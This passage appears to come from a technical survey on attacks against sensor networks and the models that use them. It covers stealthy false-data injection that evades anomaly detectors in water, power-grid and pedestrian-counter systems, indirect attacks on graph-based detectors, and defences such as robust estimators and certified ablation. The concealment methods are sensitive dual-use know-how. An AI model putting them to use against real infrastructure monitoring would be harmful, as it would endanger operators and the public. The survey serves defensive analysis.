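A random-loss test measures the average damage from scattered failures, for a given share of sensors and a given substitute for the missing readings. With enough draws, it can also put an upper limit on how common bad outcomes are. If a tester withholds a random 10 of 100 sensors 300 times and the error never passes some threshold, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all 10-sensor sets would push the error past that threshold. This is useful to an operator worried about wear and bad weather.

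Testing a model with randomly chosen sensors removed is weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker who chooses which ones to withhold. With 100 sensors, even if only 1% of the possible sets of 10 were damaging, that would be about 170 billion sets, and the attacker needs only one. If the damage depends on losing two particular sensors that back each other up, a random 10 includes both about once in 110 draws. For three particular sensors, it's about once in 1,350. Either case would barely change the average over the draws.

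Passing a test with 50% of the sensors missing doesn't guarantee that the model will cope with every loss of 30%, either. In the cavity, the model did better with S1 alone than with S1 and S3.

Testers can cover more of the risk by making the random losses cluster. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) includes one test that deletes between 25% and 75% of the points at random, and another that deletes 100 to 500 points in up to eight patches, each a random point and its nearest neighbours. The equivalent for weather stations would be to withhold whole districts or all the stations of one operator. These tests would still miss a critical group of stations scattered across the map.

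Only a search of every combination of sensors could rule that out, and a large network has too many to search. The eight sewer sensors have only 255 combinations, so a tester could try them all.

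## Monitored networks: attacks that must also avoid detection

Many sensor networks have a detector that predicts each reading from the others and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. This further limits how much an attacker can change each reading without being detected, and the limit depends on how many of the other sensors the attacker controls. A single false reading disagrees with those of neighbouring sensors, but an attacker who also controls those sensors can keep the readings consistent. However, altering more sensors could also give the detector more chances to detect the attack.

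### Ten gauges and one alarm

Suppose ten gauges measure the same temperature and agree exactly. A model uses their average, and an alarm sounds if any gauge differs by more than 3°C from the average of the other nine. If an attacker raises the readings of k gauges by δ each, every altered gauge differs from the average of the others by δ × (10 − k)/9, and every unaltered gauge by δ × k/9. The attack stays hidden if neither difference exceeds 3°C.

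| Gauges controlled | Largest hidden change to each | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0°C | 0.3°C |
| 2 | 3.4°C | 0.7°C |
| 4 | 4.5°C | 1.8°C |
| 5 | 5.4°C | 2.7°C |
| 9 | 3.0°C | 2.7°C |
| 10 | no limit | no limit |

With the detector, the first gauge the attacker controls adds 0.3°C of damage and the fifth adds 0.9°C. With a fixed limit of 3°C per gauge and no detector, each would add 0.3°C. The detector therefore makes extra gauges more valuable to the attacker, but only up to half the network. Beyond that, the untampered gauges set off the alarm because their readings differ from the false majority, and controlling more gauges adds no damage until the attacker has all ten.

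An attacker who controls all ten gauges is no longer limited by the need to avoid detection, because no uncompromised gauge is left for comparison. If the gauges can read up to 100°C too high, an attacker who controls nine does less than 3% as much damage as one who controls all ten.

### How well honest sensors predict compromised ones

*Feature Shift Detection* defines the difficulty of an attack, for the defender, as minus the mutual information between the compromised and the honest sensors. Mutual information measures how much one set of readings reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and the attack is then as hard to detect as possible. For a single sensor with normally distributed readings,

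mutual information = −½ × ln(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the sensor's variance that the other sensors can predict.

The paper simulates 25 sensors and an attacker who replaces one sensor's readings with that sensor's earlier readings in random order. Each reading looks normal, but the readings no longer rise and fall with those of the other sensors. The defender compares batches of readings, so even a weak dependence between sensors can expose the attack. The table gives the share of single-sensor attacks that the paper's main test both detected and traced to the right sensor. The second column follows from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

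| Mutual information | Variance the other sensors predict | Attacks detected and traced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 13% |

A test that examined each sensor separately caught practically none of these attacks.

Larger attacks were slightly easier to detect. In a network where every sensor depended weakly on every other, the detection rate rose from 72% with two compromised sensors to 80% with five, counting detections that flagged the wrong sensors. But the compromised sensors were harder to identify. When the dependence in the same network was strongest, the share of flagged sensors that were compromised fell from 75% to 58%, even though the share expected from random guessing rose from 8% to 20%.

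The simulations stop at five sensors out of 25, and the trend can't continue to full control. Mutual information is symmetric, so by this measure an attack on 24 sensors is exactly as hard to detect as an attack on the remaining one. If all 25 are compromised, there are no uncompromised readings to compare them with.

Real data are harder to monitor because they change over time even without an attack. A test that allowed for this drift detected only 9% of attacks on household energy records, 2% on gas sensor records and 0% on records of COVID-19 deaths. When the researchers shuffled the records to remove the drift, the test detected 96%, 100% and 83%.

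### False readings that fit the honest ones

An attacker who knows how the sensors normally vary together can evade detection much better than one who replays old readings. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests both approaches on water-distribution networks. The attacker has already disturbed the plant and alters sensor readings to hide the disturbance. The detector compresses all the readings into fewer numbers, reconstructs the readings from those numbers, and raises an alarm if the average squared error is too large.

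Replaying normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the replayed values didn't match the rest. Altering 4 of 82 sensors was enough to reduce the share of anomalies detected from 68% to 12% when the false readings preserved the usual correlations. The share of sensors an attacker needs to control therefore depends heavily on how they choose the false values.

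Four sensors may be enough because the alarm depends on an average of squared errors. A few very large errors can dominate that average, and the attacker only has to correct those.

Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2022), in *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, treat the conflict between damage and detection as a single optimisation problem. Their attacker adds random noise to the readings from a power grid and minimises

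(information the readings give about the grid) + λ × (difference from normal readings).

The first term is the mutual information between the readings and the grid's true state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of altered readings differs from that of unaltered readings. A larger λ makes the attacker more cautious.

If the attacker controls every sensor and λ = 1, the best noise has the same variances and correlations as the true signal, so it varies across the network in the same patterns as real changes in the grid.

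Ye and colleagues greedily choose which sensors to attack when the attacker is limited to k of them. Correlated noise balanced damage and concealment better than independent noise, but it requires coordination between the compromised locations. In their simulated grids, attacking a small number of sensors could cause significant disruption.

### Attacking a detector through other sensors

The detector is itself a model that an attacker can mislead. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, assume that an operator has protected the most important sensor. Their attack, BETA, alters a few other sensors to change the detector's output for the protected one, either hiding a real anomaly or causing a false alarm.

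The attacks target two detectors, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) and an extension called TopoGDN. Both forecast each sensor's next reading from recent readings of related sensors and flag the actual reading if it is too far from the forecast. False readings can therefore spoil the forecast for a sensor that the attacker never touches, as in the traffic models.

The attacker knows which sensors the detector links, sees all the current readings and can submit inputs to the detector, but doesn't know its parameters. The attack has four steps:

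1. The attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate model, to reproduce the detector's verdicts on the target.
2. GAFExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks, finds a small set of links that is enough to reproduce most of the surrogate's output. For a budget of B sensors, the attacker keeps the B − 1 most important links and takes the sensors at their ends, leaving out the target.
3. If this gives more than B sensors, the attacker keeps those with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for a sensor whose neighbours also score high.
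4. The attacker uses PGD on the surrogate to choose the false readings. Each change is at most 0.1, on a scale where a sensor's range runs from 0 to 1.

The published formulas also set all the other sensors' readings to zero instead of leaving them unchanged. This is probably a notation error, but if the code did the same, the results would mostly measure the effect of losing those sensors.

The tests use three networks: SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators; WADI, a water-distribution testbed with 127; and SJVAir, a network of 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on the target that were still correct after attacks on five sensors, which make up 9.8% of SWaT, 3.9% of WADI and 12.2% of SJVAir. Nettack is an older attack that ranks the target's neighbours by their estimated effect on the verdict.

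| Attack | GDN: SWaT | GDN: WADI | GDN: SJVAir | TopoGDN: SWaT | TopoGDN: WADI | TopoGDN: SJVAir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 98.5 | 87.5 |
| Random sensors and values | 72.6 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 96.5 | 78.8 |
| Nettack | 61.1 | 79.9 | 65.6 | 78.4 | 93.6 | 68.5 |
| PGD on Nettack's sensors | 55.2 | 75.4 | 61.4 | 72.0 | 91.4 | 65.6 |
| Nettack's changes on BETA's sensors | 44.3 | 72.8 | 38.5 | 65.3 | 79.6 | 58.0 |
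| BETA | 43.3 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 64.2 | 73.9 | 45.5 |

The choice of sensors mattered more than the method of altering them. In all six columns, moving PGD from Nettack's sensors to BETA's lowered accuracy more than switching from Nettack's changes to PGD did on BETA's sensors.

As in the heat-exchanger study, the random attack picks both the sensors and the new values at random, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sensor choice. Its changes average 0.25 to 0.5, far more than BETA's limit allows, yet they did less damage than BETA's.

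The paper's main result uses a different measure, the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. BETA lowered the score by an average of 0.50 for GDN and 0.36 for TopoGDN. The paper reports these drops as 50.45% and 36.07%, but they are percentage points.

How much the targeting seems to add also depends on the measure. For GDN on the air-quality data, random changes reduced F1 by 88% as much as BETA did, but reduced correct verdicts by only 19% as much.

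### From one sensor to all but the target

Xaviar and Ardakanian also varied the budget from one to six sensors and ran a version of the attack that could alter every sensor except the target, with the same limit on each change. That version is close to a full-control attack, so its results can be used to calculate an approximate damage ratio.

For GDN on the air-quality network, altering one sensor reduced correct verdicts from 86% to 50%. Altering six reduced them to 25%, and altering all 40 reduced them to 23%. Altering one sensor therefore did 57% as much damage as altering all of them, and altering six did 96% as much. On SWaT, the corresponding figures were 28% and 83%. On WADI, altering one sensor reduced correct verdicts only from 90% to 88%, but altering six reduced them to 62%.

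These ratios are uncertain because they are based on counts of verdicts that cross a threshold, and because the unlimited attack may not be the strongest possible. Elsewhere in the same paper, attacking six air-quality sensors reduced correct verdicts to 20%, compared with 23% when all 40 were attacked. The gap between attacking six sensors and attacking all of them was larger for TopoGDN, so an attacker may need more sensors to mislead TopoGDN.

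Ranking sensors only by their position in the graph was less effective. On the air-quality data, attacking six sensors chosen by eigenvector centrality alone left 37% of verdicts correct, compared with 20% when the attacker also used the explanation tool.

The tests of BETA record only whether the target sensor is flagged, not whether the altered sensors set off alarms, so they don't show that the attack can escape detection by the whole network. GDN normally raises an alarm if any sensor's error is too large, so an operator might still notice the attack. The results do show that protecting one critical sensor is not enough if the detector relies on unprotected sensors to judge it.

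### The attack margin for pedestrian counters

The September 2026 study *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* examines attacks that must also avoid triggering an alarm. Its model uses 58 counters in Melbourne to estimate pedestrian flow on 9,842 street segments, with each direction counted as a separate segment. Only 1.18% of segments have a counter, so an attacker has many ways to invent a plausible pattern of flow.

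The defence relies on a conservation law. People who walk into a junction must also walk out of it, apart from those who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. The alarm score is the gap between predicted and reported counts plus the amount by which the estimated flows violate this law. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary hours raise an alarm.

Damage is the total absolute change in the estimated flows divided by their original total. The attack margin compares the worst damage an attacker can do below the alarm threshold with and without the conservation law:

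attack margin = 1 − (damage with the law) / (damage without it).

A margin of 0 means that the law gives no protection, and a margin of 1 means that it prevents all the damage.

| Devices controlled | Share of fleet | Damage without the law | Damage with the law | Attack margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 34.5% | 62.8% | about 51% | 0.19 |

As the attacker gains devices, the damage grows and the law prevents a smaller share of it. The absolute reduction still rises, from about 5 points with one device to 12 points with twenty.

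Damage per extra device falls from 9.4 points for the first to 2.0 for the twentieth. The study attributes this to overlap, because neighbouring counters influence the same streets. The ten gauges behave differently because they all measure the same quantity, so each additional false gauge leaves less evidence that the others are false. Melbourne's counters are too sparse for such close cross-checking.

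The conservation law makes extra devices relatively more useful. Without the law, twenty devices do about seven times as much damage as one. With it, they do about twelve times as much. An attacker who controls one or two counters can rarely invent a flow that balances at every junction and also changes the estimates much, but an attacker who controls a third of the fleet can invent one that nearly balances across a whole area.

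The law can rule out at most 41% of the independent directions in which a perfectly hidden attack could change the flows, whether the attacker has one device or twenty. Counting the possible attacks therefore doesn't explain why the margin falls, so the remaining attacks must become more damaging as the attacker gains devices.

The protection depends on using the real street map. With five compromised devices, the margin was 0.39, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the map with a graph that linked places by distance. Applying the law only in training gave a margin of 0.15, and applying it only in the detector gave 0.21. The full defence raised the average error of the model's ordinary estimates by 1.5%.

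These figures come from one attack algorithm and twenty sets of devices for each budget, so the true worst case could be higher. According to the study, a stronger attack should lower the margin, but it could also raise the margin by doing more damage to the unprotected model. The tests also stop at 34.5% of the fleet, so the damage can't be compared with what an attacker could do by controlling every device.

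### How long a consistent attack lasts

The pedestrian study also measured how long attacks on five devices went undetected, and the table gives the median times. In the coordinated attack, the false counts all fit one invented pattern of flow, much like false data that passes a linear residual test in a power grid. The optimised attack uses full knowledge of the model and the alarm.

| Attack | Without the law | With the law |
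|---|---|---|
| Replay of old counts | 18 hours | 15 hours |
| Coordinated false flow | 95 hours | 31 hours |
| Optimised attack | not detected within a week | 64 hours |

With the same number of devices, coordination made the attack last about five times as long without the law and twice as long with it. The 64-hour result is odd because the optimised attack is supposed to stay below the alarm threshold. The detection could be explained by the threshold adapting over time, or by the method for keeping the attack below it being approximate.

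Altering every sensor may still be detectable if the detector compares readings with past readings as well as with one another. The early pandemic provides a natural test, because Melbourne's counts fell about tenfold without an attack. The study's detector flagged 42% of hours in the first month, and the researchers note that such a fall initially looks the same as a coordinated attack that scales down the counts. After 19 days, the detector had adjusted to the new level. An attacker who controlled every counter might therefore set off many alarms at first, but if the operator dismissed them, the detector could adjust to the false counts.

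## Estimators that tolerate a minority of false sensors

A defender can also combine sensor readings so that a few false ones do limited damage, even if no one detects them.

Suppose eleven thermometers in a room read 19.5°C, 19.6°C and so on up to 20.5°C. The mean and the median (the middle reading) are both 20.0°C. If an attacker changes the lowest reading to 1,020°C, the mean rises to about 111°C, and a larger false reading would raise it further, without limit. The median rises to 20.1°C and stays there however large the false reading is.

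The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of readings that an attacker must control to move the estimate without limit. With eleven thermometers, it is 1/11 for the mean and 6/11 for the median. Five false readings can't push the median above 20.5°C, the highest honest reading, but a sixth lets the attacker set it to anything.

The median resists false readings, but it is less accurate than the mean when all eleven thermometers are honest. Its typical error is then about 23% larger, if the thermometers' errors are independent and normally distributed. A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee that the damage below it is small. If the honest readings ran from 10°C to 30°C, five false ones could move the median by 10°C.

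### Recovering the state of a moving system

Unlike the thermometers, the sensors on a vehicle or in a plant measure different quantities. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They assume that known linear equations determine how the system's state changes and what each sensor should read. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to s sensors and can make them report anything.

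The defender can always recover the true state only if any two different states would produce different readings at more than 2s sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, use the equivalent condition that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2s are removed.

Suppose states A and B produce different readings at only 2s sensors, and split those sensors into two groups of s. The defender receives readings that fit A in the first group, B in the second, and both states everywhere else. Either A is true and the attacker has falsified the second group, or B is true and the attacker has falsified the first. Both explanations require s false sensors, so the defender has no way to tell which is right.

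If every two states produce different readings on at least 2s + 1 sensors, the true state can be identified even when an attacker controls up to s sensors. At most s readings are inconsistent with the true state, while at least s + 1 uncompromised readings are inconsistent with any other state. This condition requires more than 2s sensors in total, so the attacker must control fewer than half.

The actual limit is often much lower. Suppose a car travels along a straight road at constant speed, with three position sensors and four speedometers. Two possible speeds would eventually produce different readings at all seven sensors, because the positions would drift apart. But two possible positions at the same speed would produce different readings only at the three position sensors, so the defender can correct just one false sensor out of seven. If two false position sensors both placed the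 car 50 metres ahead of its true position, they would outnumber the third, and the four speedometers couldn't show which position was correct.

*Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2018) summarises this limit in a security index δ, the smallest number of sensors at which two different behaviours of the system can differ. The defender can detect any attack on fewer than δ sensors and correct any attack on fewer than δ/2. The car has an index of 3, so the defender can correct one false sensor and detect two, but three can deceive the defender completely. In the paper's example, a system has seven sensors and an index of 5, so the defender can detect four false sensors and correct two.

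Finding the true state can take a lot of computation. The direct method tries every set of sensors that could be the honest ones, and if 10 of 50 may be false, there are about 10 billion sets. Tan and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general. It becomes much easier if the defender can split the motion into independent parts and at least 2s + 1 sensors can determine each part, where s is the number of sensors that may be false. The defender then estimates each part separately from each of those sensors and takes the most common estimate.

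Tan and colleagues also consider systems whose state can still be determined after the loss of any s sensors, but not always after the loss of 2s. The defender may then be unable to identify the true state, but can narrow it down to a finite number of candidates. If two of the car's sensors may be false, there are at most three possible positions, one from each position sensor. A controller can brake early enough for all three, though it will sometimes brake unnecessarily. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the system's state, its equations and the defence.

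These conditions assume that the equations are exact and, in their basic form, that readings from uncompromised sensors have no noise. With noise, two states may produce different readings at enough sensors to meet the conditions, but the differences may be too small to detect.

### False data that fit the grid equations

In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter described an attack on power grids that makes every reading consistent with a false state. Grid operators usually have more meter readings than unknowns. They find the state that best fits the readings, then calculate the residual, which is the gap between the actual readings and those expected from the estimated state. A large residual suggests bad data.

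In the linear approximation, the readings equal H × state + noise, where the matrix H describes the grid. An attacker who knows H can pick any false shift c in the state and add H × c to the readings. The estimated state moves by c and the readings it implies move by H × c, so the residual doesn't change and the attack passes the test however large c is.

Suppose three substations, A, B and C, have identical lines between them, with a meter on each line. In the linear approximation, the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. Altering one reading breaks this equation, but adding 50 megawatts to the readings for both A to B and A to C preserves it, so an attacker needs only two of the three meters. In general, with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a hidden attack, because the remaining meters supply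 fewer than n equations. Far fewer meters may be enough if they are in the right places.

Tang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for systems that change over time. The residual is zero exactly when the attack signal is a possible behaviour of the system.

The defender can prevent hidden attacks by protecting enough meters to determine the state on their own. A hidden attack must have the form H × c and leave every protected reading unchanged, and only c = 0 does both. The defender must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which is two in the three-substation grid. A moving system can need fewer protected sensors, because each one supplies a series of readings. In the car, protecting all four speedometers wouldn't stop an attacker from falsifying the position, but protecting one position sensor would prevent every hidden attack, because its readings over time determine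 both position and speed.

### Why further false sensors can add less damage

The 2025 fusion study, *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, tests a defence that still works when most of the sensors are false. In its simulations, 50 noisy sensors measure a vehicle's position. The defender predicts the next reading from the earlier ones it accepted, and discards any reading too far from the prediction.

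An attacker who knows about this check can put every false reading just inside the same edge of the permitted range. The defender therefore adds a second check, which sorts the remaining readings into 25 bins by their distance from the prediction. Each bin has a cap learned from honest data, and the defender discards any excess. Few honest readings fall near the edge, so the bins there have room for only a few false ones. Further false readings have to go into bins closer to the prediction, where they do less harm, until those bins are also full.

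The table gives the normalised error, in units of 10⁻⁵, when the attacker knows the defence and picks the most damaging sensors.

| Sensors attacked | First check only | Loose cap | Medium cap | Strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 40.9 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 61.2 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 83.4 | 44.7 | 18.6 | 9.3 |

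With the first check alone, every ten extra false sensors add 19 to 22 units of error. With the medium cap, the first ten add 7.7, the next ten add 5.7 and the rest add nothing. The damage therefore levels off because of the defence, not because of how sensor fusion works in general.

The medium cap more than doubles the error when there is no attack. Part of this increase comes from the first check, which is also stricter in the capped versions. It keeps 80% of the differences between unattacked sensor readings and the prediction, instead of 99.9%.

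Tolerating 40 false sensors out of 50 doesn't contradict the limit of one half, because the prediction gives the defender information from before the current readings. But false readings that get through also affect later predictions. When the attacker always pushed in the same direction, the error under the medium cap rose from 18.6 after 150 steps to 60.0 after 300,000. At the 1,000 readings per second used elsewhere in the study, 300,000 steps would take five minutes.

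Removing every false reading would still leave some damage. When 40 randomly chosen sensors are attacked, an estimator that excludes exactly those sensors has an error of 5.0. The error rises to 22.1 if the attacker instead takes over the sensors whose unaltered readings lie furthest to one side, because the remaining ten all err towards the other side. To do this, the attacker has to know every sensor's unaltered reading and change which sensors it controls from moment to moment.

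### Certificates from randomly removed inputs

A learned model has no known equations from which to derive a limit like 2s. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such a limit for image classifiers by removing most of the pixels. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each keeping a different random set of k pixels, and the most common label is the final output.

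An attacker who alters ρ of the d pixels can affect only the copies that contain at least one of them. Their share is

Δ = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from d − ρ) / (number of ways to choose k from d),

or roughly 1 − (1 − k/d)^ρ. If the correct label wins more than 50% + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to those ρ pixels. In practice, the classifier estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

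Removing more pixels makes Δ smaller but the image harder to recognise. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) gives the accuracy for different values of k, and the share of images certified against any change to 25 pixels. The Δ column is calculated from the formula.

| Pixels kept | Δ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 of 784 | 15% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
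| MNIST, 15 of 784 | 39% | 86.3% | 4.3% |
| MNIST, 25 of 784 | 56% | 93.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR10, 25 of 1,024 | 46% | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR10, 50 of 1,024 | 72% | 74.7% | 0% |

Certified accuracy falls to zero once Δ exceeds 50%, because no label can receive more than 100% of the votes. Certifying even 13% of CIFAR10 images against changes to 2.4% of their pixels reduces ordinary accuracy to 68%, compared with about 94% for an undefended model.

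Certifying predictions against fewer altered pixels sacrifices less accuracy. Levine and Feizi report certificates that cover a median of 8 altered pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, or about 1% and 0.03% of the image. The medians for an earlier method that adds random noise are 4 and 1. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) cautions that the median describes only a small part of the relationship between accuracy and the number of altered pixels.

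Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier directly. The median attack had to change 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, and the classifier lost about 2.3% in ordinary accuracy. The certificate holds even if attackers know the defence, because the counting argument doesn't depend on how they choose the pixels. The 31-pixel median isn't guaranteed, since a better attack might need fewer.

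For a model that outputs a number, the median of the copies' outputs can replace the vote. If fewer than half the copies contain a false reading, the median stays within the range of outputs from the clean copies.

But random removal can't protect a sensor the model can't do without. For the correct answer to win a majority, more than half the copies would have to include that sensor, and an attacker who controlled it could then falsify all of those copies. The inlet velocity of the heat exchanger is probably such a sensor. Wearable devices are a borderline case. If the model ran separately on each of the three devices and took a vote, a false ankle device would be outvoted only when the wrist and chest were both right, and the wrist alone recognised walking just 53% of the time.

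### Training with missing sensors

A simpler defence is to hide random sensors from the model during training but use all of them afterwards. The model then has to learn several ways of reaching the same answer. This should help when readings go missing, and it seems to have helped in the tests of random station loss.

Training a model to work without some of its sensors doesn't ensure that it will tolerate false readings, because it may still rely entirely on a sensor when that sensor is present. Kurniawan and colleagues trained their feature-removable model this way, yet an attacker who knew the model and controlled the ankle device still succeeded 83% of the time on average. Their results don't show how much the training helped or how much it reduced accuracy.

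### Penalties on concentrated sensitivity

Another option is to penalise the model during training for relying too heavily on a few inputs. However, a penalty that only rewards a higher effective perturbation dimension could make the model worse. In the 100-sensor example, raising every sensitivity to 10 would increase the dimension from 15.2 to 100 and reduce the damage ratio of the best single sensor from 21.7% to 1%. But an adversary controlling that sensor could still do 10ε of damage, and one controlling all 100 sensors could do 1,000ε instead of 46ε.

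Penalising the sum of squared sensitivities avoids this. Suppose ten thermometers measure the same temperature and the model's total sensitivity to it has to be 1. Relying on one thermometer gives a sum of 1, while spreading the sensitivity equally gives ten times 0.1², or 0.1. The penalty therefore favours the even spread, which reduces the damage one false thermometer can do from ε to 0.1ε. A penalty on the sum of absolute sensitivities wouldn't help, because that sum is 1 either way.

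The penalty works only where sensors duplicate one another. If only one sensor measures a quantity, the penalty makes the model respond less to real changes in that quantity, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Spreading influence evenly across sensors also amounts to taking a mean, so one unbounded reading can still move the output without limit. None of the heat-exchanger, traffic, weather or wearable studies seems to have tested such a penalty, alone or against an attacker who knew about it, so the only support for it is this arithmetic.

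### Rebuilding readings for traffic signals

A defender can repair a model's inputs instead of changing the model. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic signal controllers, which use sensor readings to decide which lanes get a green light. A separate detector flags suspicious readings, and MDRC replaces them before they reach the controller.

MDRC is a diffusion model, like GenCast. It treats a false reading as a true one with noise added and removes the noise in steps, guided by recent traffic states and signal changes. If a reading is missing, it keeps the known readings fixed and fills in the missing one to match. Li and colleagues trained it on several cities so that it could adapt to a new city with little data.

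Under attacks that add noise or target the controller's decisions, MDRC reportedly reduces average travel time by 6.77%. This comparison appears to be with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based defence. The gains over an undefended controller are often much larger. In the strongest attack on one controller in Jinan, the average journey took 521 seconds without a defence, 388 with RobustLight and 286 with MDRC. In a few cases, though, MDRC was worse than no defence. Under one attack on another controller in Hangzhou, the average journey took 314 seconds without a defence and 331 with MDRC.

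These attacks can change every reading, so the tests with missing sensors are closer to a sparse attack. Each intersection has four sensors, one for each direction. The table gives the travel time in seconds, averaged from the published results of ten tests covering two controllers and five traffic datasets.

| Sensors lost at each intersection | No recovery | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
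| West | 425 | 323 | 328 |
| West and east | 1,004 | 664 | 534 |

Li and colleagues calculate their headline figure, a 12.75% improvement over RobustLight, by adding up the travel times in these tests. All the gain comes from the cases with two lost sensors. With one lost, MDRC was slightly worse than RobustLight.

With two sensors lost, ignoring all the sensors would often have been better. Signals on a fixed timetable averaged 416 seconds on the same datasets, and MDRC beat them in only five of the ten tests.

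MDRC also did worse than RobustLight in New York when it had no data from that city and a quarter of the readings were missing. Li and colleagues suggest that poorly reconstructed readings at a few intersections spread through the controller's graph and made congestion worse elsewhere.

The results also depend on the detector. With half the readings missing in Jinan, travel time fell by 45% when the detector found 80% of the missing channels and by 31% when it found 60%. Li and colleagues assumed that the detector never flags a correct reading, and they don't report how much MDRC would harm the controller in ordinary operation if it replaced good data. MDRC takes about 28 milliseconds of computation in each one-second control cycle.

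They also didn't test an attacker who knows about MDRC. Their strongest attackers can query the controller and pick the changes that most disrupt its decisions, but don't account for the repair step. An attacker who did could look for false readings that MDRC would leave in place or turn into a plausible but wrong traffic state.
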